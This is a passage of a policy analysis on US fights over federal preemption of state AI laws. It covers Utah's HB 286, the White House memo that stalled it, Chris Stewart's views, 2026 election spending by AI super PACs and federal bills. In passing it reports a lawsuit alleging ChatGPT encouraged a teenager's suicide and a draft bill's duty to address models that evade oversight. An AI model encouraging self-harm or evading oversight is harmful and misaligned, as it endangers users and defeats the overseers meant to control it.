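This may underrate how state laws encourage companies to negotiate. A company that faces many state laws has a reason to ask Congress for a single one, as the industry's $10 million campaign did in November 2025. After a moratorium removed the state laws, the same company would lose little if Congress did nothing. CSIS made a similar complaint about the executive order, which it said "puts the cart before the horse" by attacking state laws now and leaving the federal framework for later.

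The objection about timing no longer applies once Congress has its own rules to offer. In April 2026 Blackburn promoted a bill that would create a single federal rulebook, ban companion chatbots for minors, and include her Kids Online Safety Act. Her support for it is consistent with her objection to the moratorium nine months earlier. Blackburn's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* lists Carson's nonprofit, Americans for Responsible Innovation, among the groups backing the bill.

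### Small firms and China

The main economic argument for preemption is that following many laws at once is costly. A start-up with ten employees may need much the same legal advice as a very large company, so the cost takes a larger share of its money. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, urged Congress to adopt a national framework promptly. He complained that state governments were importing "European-style technocratic regulatory policies".

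Supporters of preemption usually illustrate the burden of state AI laws by counting bills, as Sacks did when Trump signed the executive order. Longe and Barkley (2025) noted that the bills of 2025 came from lawmakers in 45 states, and Reason cited a National Conference of State Legislatures count showing that 38 states had passed AI measures by July. But by Sacks's figures only about one bill in ten became law, and many of those laws, such as Utah's rule on police use of AI, impose no requirements on small developers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center gave a more concrete example, the compliance burden of California's privacy law.

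Legislators can also exempt small firms, and the Utah bill that Stewart backed in 2026 covered only large AI developers. The argument about small firms is therefore mainly an objection to broad state laws on how businesses use AI, and only a weak one to the kind of law he was defending.

Stewart cannot dismiss the argument about China as easily, because he shares its premise. The Dispatch reported that Vice President J.D. Vance had asked whether Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", and Bush thought that varied state rules would hold the country back. Stewart answers that trust is itself an advantage in the contest with China. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* made a related argument about the domestic market, saying that widespread adoption "cannot occur until AI is worthy of the public's trust". Stewart is not listed as a contributor.

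Impressions from meetings abroad are weak evidence that state AI laws create trust, though trust may well matter to American customers and allies. The opposing argument, that state laws would help China catch up, is also weak when applied to a notice telling Utah consumers that they are talking to a chatbot, which seems unlikely to have that effect. Compulsory testing, however, could delay a new model, so its supporters need to say how long testing would take and what would happen if a model failed.

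### A split over principle

The Washington Examiner's *An important new AI battle is just beginning* (2025) called the Senate's removal of the moratorium a mistake and said that few things "divide Republicans more effectively" than the choice between local and federal rules. The same outlet published Haskins's defence of the states and, later, his *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*, in which he complained that the administration was now pressing Republican states to give up their own AI bills.

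Preemption also had supporters within the states. Leaders of the John Locke Foundation in North Carolina, the Mackinac Center in Michigan and other free-market groups that work mainly on state policy signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, which called for preemption in January 2026. Longe and Barkley, writing for the James Madison Institute in Florida, said that state legislators and attorneys general who fought preemption were "protecting turf".

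These groups think their position is compatible with federalism. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argued that a ban on state laws about the design and performance of AI models was consistent with federalism because the Constitution also protects a national market.

Fiefia told a campaign meeting in 2026 that standing up for states' rights was especially important when a fellow Republican was in power, according to an Associated Press story that Future Caucus reposted. Daniel McCay, the Republican state senator he was challenging, objected to regulation itself and was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations". Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia was still debating preemption in December 2026, on a panel with a technology industry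 representative and a privacy advocate.

The America First Policy Institute, Stewart's own think tank, took a middle position. Its paper *An America First Federal AI Framework* backed Trump's order and attacked Colorado's law for imposing "ideological outcomes". But it recommended that the administration act against "only the most egregious state excesses" and that federal standards build on the transparency and child-safety laws of Utah and Arkansas. In March 2026 the institute's AI director praised Trump's proposed framework for Congress because it would "preserve key areas of state sovereignty" (Mahmood (2026), in *National Framework Will Help Ensure American AI Dominance*).

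Stewart did not sign either statement, but his comments about Utah are compatible with both, and equally with Fiefia's broader defence of the states. The two views differ on laws like Colorado's, and Stewart has no recorded position on whether the federal government should leave Colorado's law alone.

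## Utah's AI bill, the 2026 elections and what Stewart wants from Washington

### HB 286 and the White House memo

Stewart's view of Utah's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, is better documented than his view of Colorado's law. Doug Fiefia, who had organised Utah's legislators against the moratorium, introduced the bill early in 2026. He was inspired by the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family is suing OpenAI and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

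The bill applied to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion), a threshold that only very large models reach. The heaviest duties fell on developers earning at least $500 million a year. As Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) set out, these companies would have had to:

- publish a safety plan;
- publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach;
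- report safety incidents to Utah's Office of AI Policy within 15 days.

The bill would have let whistleblowers sue and imposed civil penalties on companies that broke its rules. Most of its requirements concerned disclosure, so Utah would have learned how developers planned to handle risks. Stewart wanted to go further, with testing before release.

A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286 in late January. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state governments, wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader of the Utah Senate. The office was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026). Its one-page statement gave no legal justification, Utah Public Radio (2026) reported.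 Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had national security concerns, but did not explain them when KUER asked.

Accounts differ on where the bill died. Broadband Breakfast reported that it died in the Senate. Reports from the time say it died in the House. News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill* described how House members had "circled" the bill, or put it on hold, before a floor vote. Fiefia said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the bill never came to a vote, which also suggests it died in the House. The bill was dead when the session closed on 6 March, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

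The bill's supporters blamed the White House. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* that the memo caused "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". KUER reported that the bill had been stalled since the beginning of February, so it was already in some difficulty before the memo, but the White House's intervention probably caused its defeat. House Speaker Mike Schultz, who had signed Fiefia's letter against the moratorium in 2025, now said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the bill.

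Other Republicans objected to the pressure. Governor Cox said at a conference in Washington that "regulation should be left to the states", though he was more tolerant of companies developing models to compete with China than of those selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah and other states to drop such bills. A separate Utah bill on chatbots that simulate relationships passed the House and went to the Senate.

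Stewart published his article praising Utah's approach 11 days after the memo. His recorded comment on the White House's intervention came in June, when he told the Deseret News that he was "disappointed". The newspaper quoted only that word and paraphrased the rest as disappointment at a move to prevent state-level regulation.

### The June primaries and the November elections

Fiefia ran for the state Senate against Daniel McCay, a fellow Republican who thought the bill's failure was a good thing. McCay pointed out that the bill went beyond child safety, for instance by protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, The Journal reported. Fiefia won the primary on 23 June by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and by late November he was senator-elect. AI was not necessarily the reason he won. State Senate president Stuart Adams lost his primary the same day, according to KSL's *Stuart Adams, Trevor Lee,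 Dan McCay lose reelection bids in Utah Legislature*, so voters may have been tired of incumbents.

In another Utah primary that month, Defending Our Values, the Republican super PAC Stewart leads, spent nearly $880,000 on advertisements for Representative Celeste Maloy, who was running against former state lawmaker Phil Lyman. Maloy had been Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress and succeeded him when he resigned. She had also been a go-between for Utah lawmakers and the White House after the administration stopped HB 286. Stewart told the Deseret News that the super PAC interviewed her about AI legislation like any other candidate before endorsing her.

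Maloy evidently won. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported on 9 July that Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and that all but one had won.

The exception was Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom Leading the Future had made its first target. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First's founders had expected it to be outspent, but it spent nearly twice as much as its rival in the two networks' most prominent contest, and Bores still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear defeat for Public First's policies.

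Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in November's closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. This was a poor result for networks trying to win influence among Republicans, though the tally left out safer seats. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race. It was the most the network spent on a competitive general election.

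Public First overstated the results when it called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Graham's opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Much of the hostility to AI was therefore about data centres, on which Defending Our Values is neutral, and is weak evidence of whether voters want state or federal rules for AI models.

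### Anthropic's money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First. The gift became an issue in Maloy's primary, where Lyman presented the super PAC's support as proof that she was complicit in Anthropic's effort to shape the rules for its own industry. He said she didn't need to coordinate with the company for people to know "they're buying your steak dinner".

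AI companies have an interest in how Congress and the states regulate AI. Large developers may even gain from strict rules that smaller rivals find harder to afford. This applies less to a bill like HB 286, which would have put its heaviest duties on large developers and none on small ones.

The group says Anthropic does not pay for its election work and is far from its only donor. A spokesman told CNBC that the $20 million could be used only to educate the public about AI policy. Carson said employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given money. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June and that Anthropic had added nothing to its first gift, which would make Anthropic's share a quarter of the total.

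This answers the charge that the group depends wholly on one company, but not the worry about influence, because money for public education can free up other money for elections. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check Carson's account of the other three quarters. None of this shows that Anthropic chose Stewart's positions. He had asked Congress to restrict social media in 2023, almost three years before he helped found the group.

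### Preemption with federal rules

Stewart has objected to the White House blocking state AI rules, but he is not known to have said that Congress should never override them. Much of the evidence suggests that he would accept federal preemption if it came with adequate federal rules.

Stewart's 2023 proposal to keep children under 16 off social media would have set one national age limit instead of leaving the matter to the states. This strongly suggests that he did not object in principle to federal regulation of technology. It does not show that he wanted to preempt state laws, since Congress can set a minimum and let states go further.

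In June 2026 Stewart told the Deseret News that regulating AI was "an 80/20 issue", meaning that about 80 per cent of voters wanted it, and that the group's whole purpose was "to advocate for these types of guidance from the federal government". Although he was disappointed that the administration had blocked a state's rules, he was encouraged by recent executive actions that requested early federal access to new models for testing. At the start of that month Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced models.

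Stewart may have used the word "guidance" loosely. Advice that companies could ignore would not preempt state laws. If he meant enforceable rules, Congress would have to decide whether states could add to them, and he has not said which he would prefer.

Carson has been more explicit, telling CNBC in July that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" once Washington had a "comprehensive federal approach" to the problems of AI. Stewart has not publicly adopted that condition, but the group they founded has acted in keeping with it. Public First Action's first advertisement, launched on the same day as the White House's letter about HB 286, supported Senator Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and her TRUMP America AI Act. The latter seeks to write Trump's call for a national framework into law, as Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) noted.

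Public First and Leading the Future are closer on policy than their spending against each other suggests. Leading the Future wants a single national framework, but it supported the final, weaker version of New York's RAISE Act and denies that it opposes state laws. Public First is more favourable to state laws and has fought attempts to preempt them. The two networks disagree mainly about how strong federal rules must be before they replace state laws.

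### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress soon had a proposal that could test this position. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use or deploy them.

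Unlike the moratorium, the draft contained federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", which the drafters defined as a foreseeable and material risk of either:

- death or injury to more than 50 people; or
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Developers would also have had to explain how they protect a model's files from theft and what they do about models that evade oversight. Penalties for violations could have reached $1 million a day. State attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal government, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) called "cooperative federalism".

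The draft would have replaced the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, and probably much of HB 286 if Utah had passed it. Utah's requirement that businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI would have had a good chance of surviving, because it regulates use. But the boundary between use and development is uncertain. If a state forbade chatbots to encourage self-harm, a company could argue that it can comply only by training its model differently, which would make the law a rule on development. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers warned in a letter of 16 June that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

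Carson, speaking as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". He said the draft turned the current floor for state AI legislation into a "federal ceiling", so that states could not respond to new harms. His group was already running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Public First is not known to have responded separately. The Deseret News published its interview with Stewart five days after the draft appeared, but reported no comment from him on the draft.

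Carson's objection in June and his acceptance of preemption in July are compatible if he thought the draft was not "comprehensive". On that view, a federal bill's sponsors have to show that it protects people at least as well as the state laws it removes. LawAI, a legal research institute, also opposed the draft as written but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

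On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced a separate bill based on part of the draft (Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with stricter duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in these areas, which were the core of HB 286. State rules protecting minors would survive, so Utah might still have been able to require the child protection plans. Broadband Breakfast reported that, according to a summary Trahan published on 19 November, more protective state laws would also stand. That would make the federal standard a floor and meet Carson's main objection.

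In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would come closer to the testing Stewart wanted. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. It would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised these terms in September from a Reuters report. At that point the senators had not yet published a text and still disagreed over who would run the tests.

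Scalise told CNBC in July that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a preemption law. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
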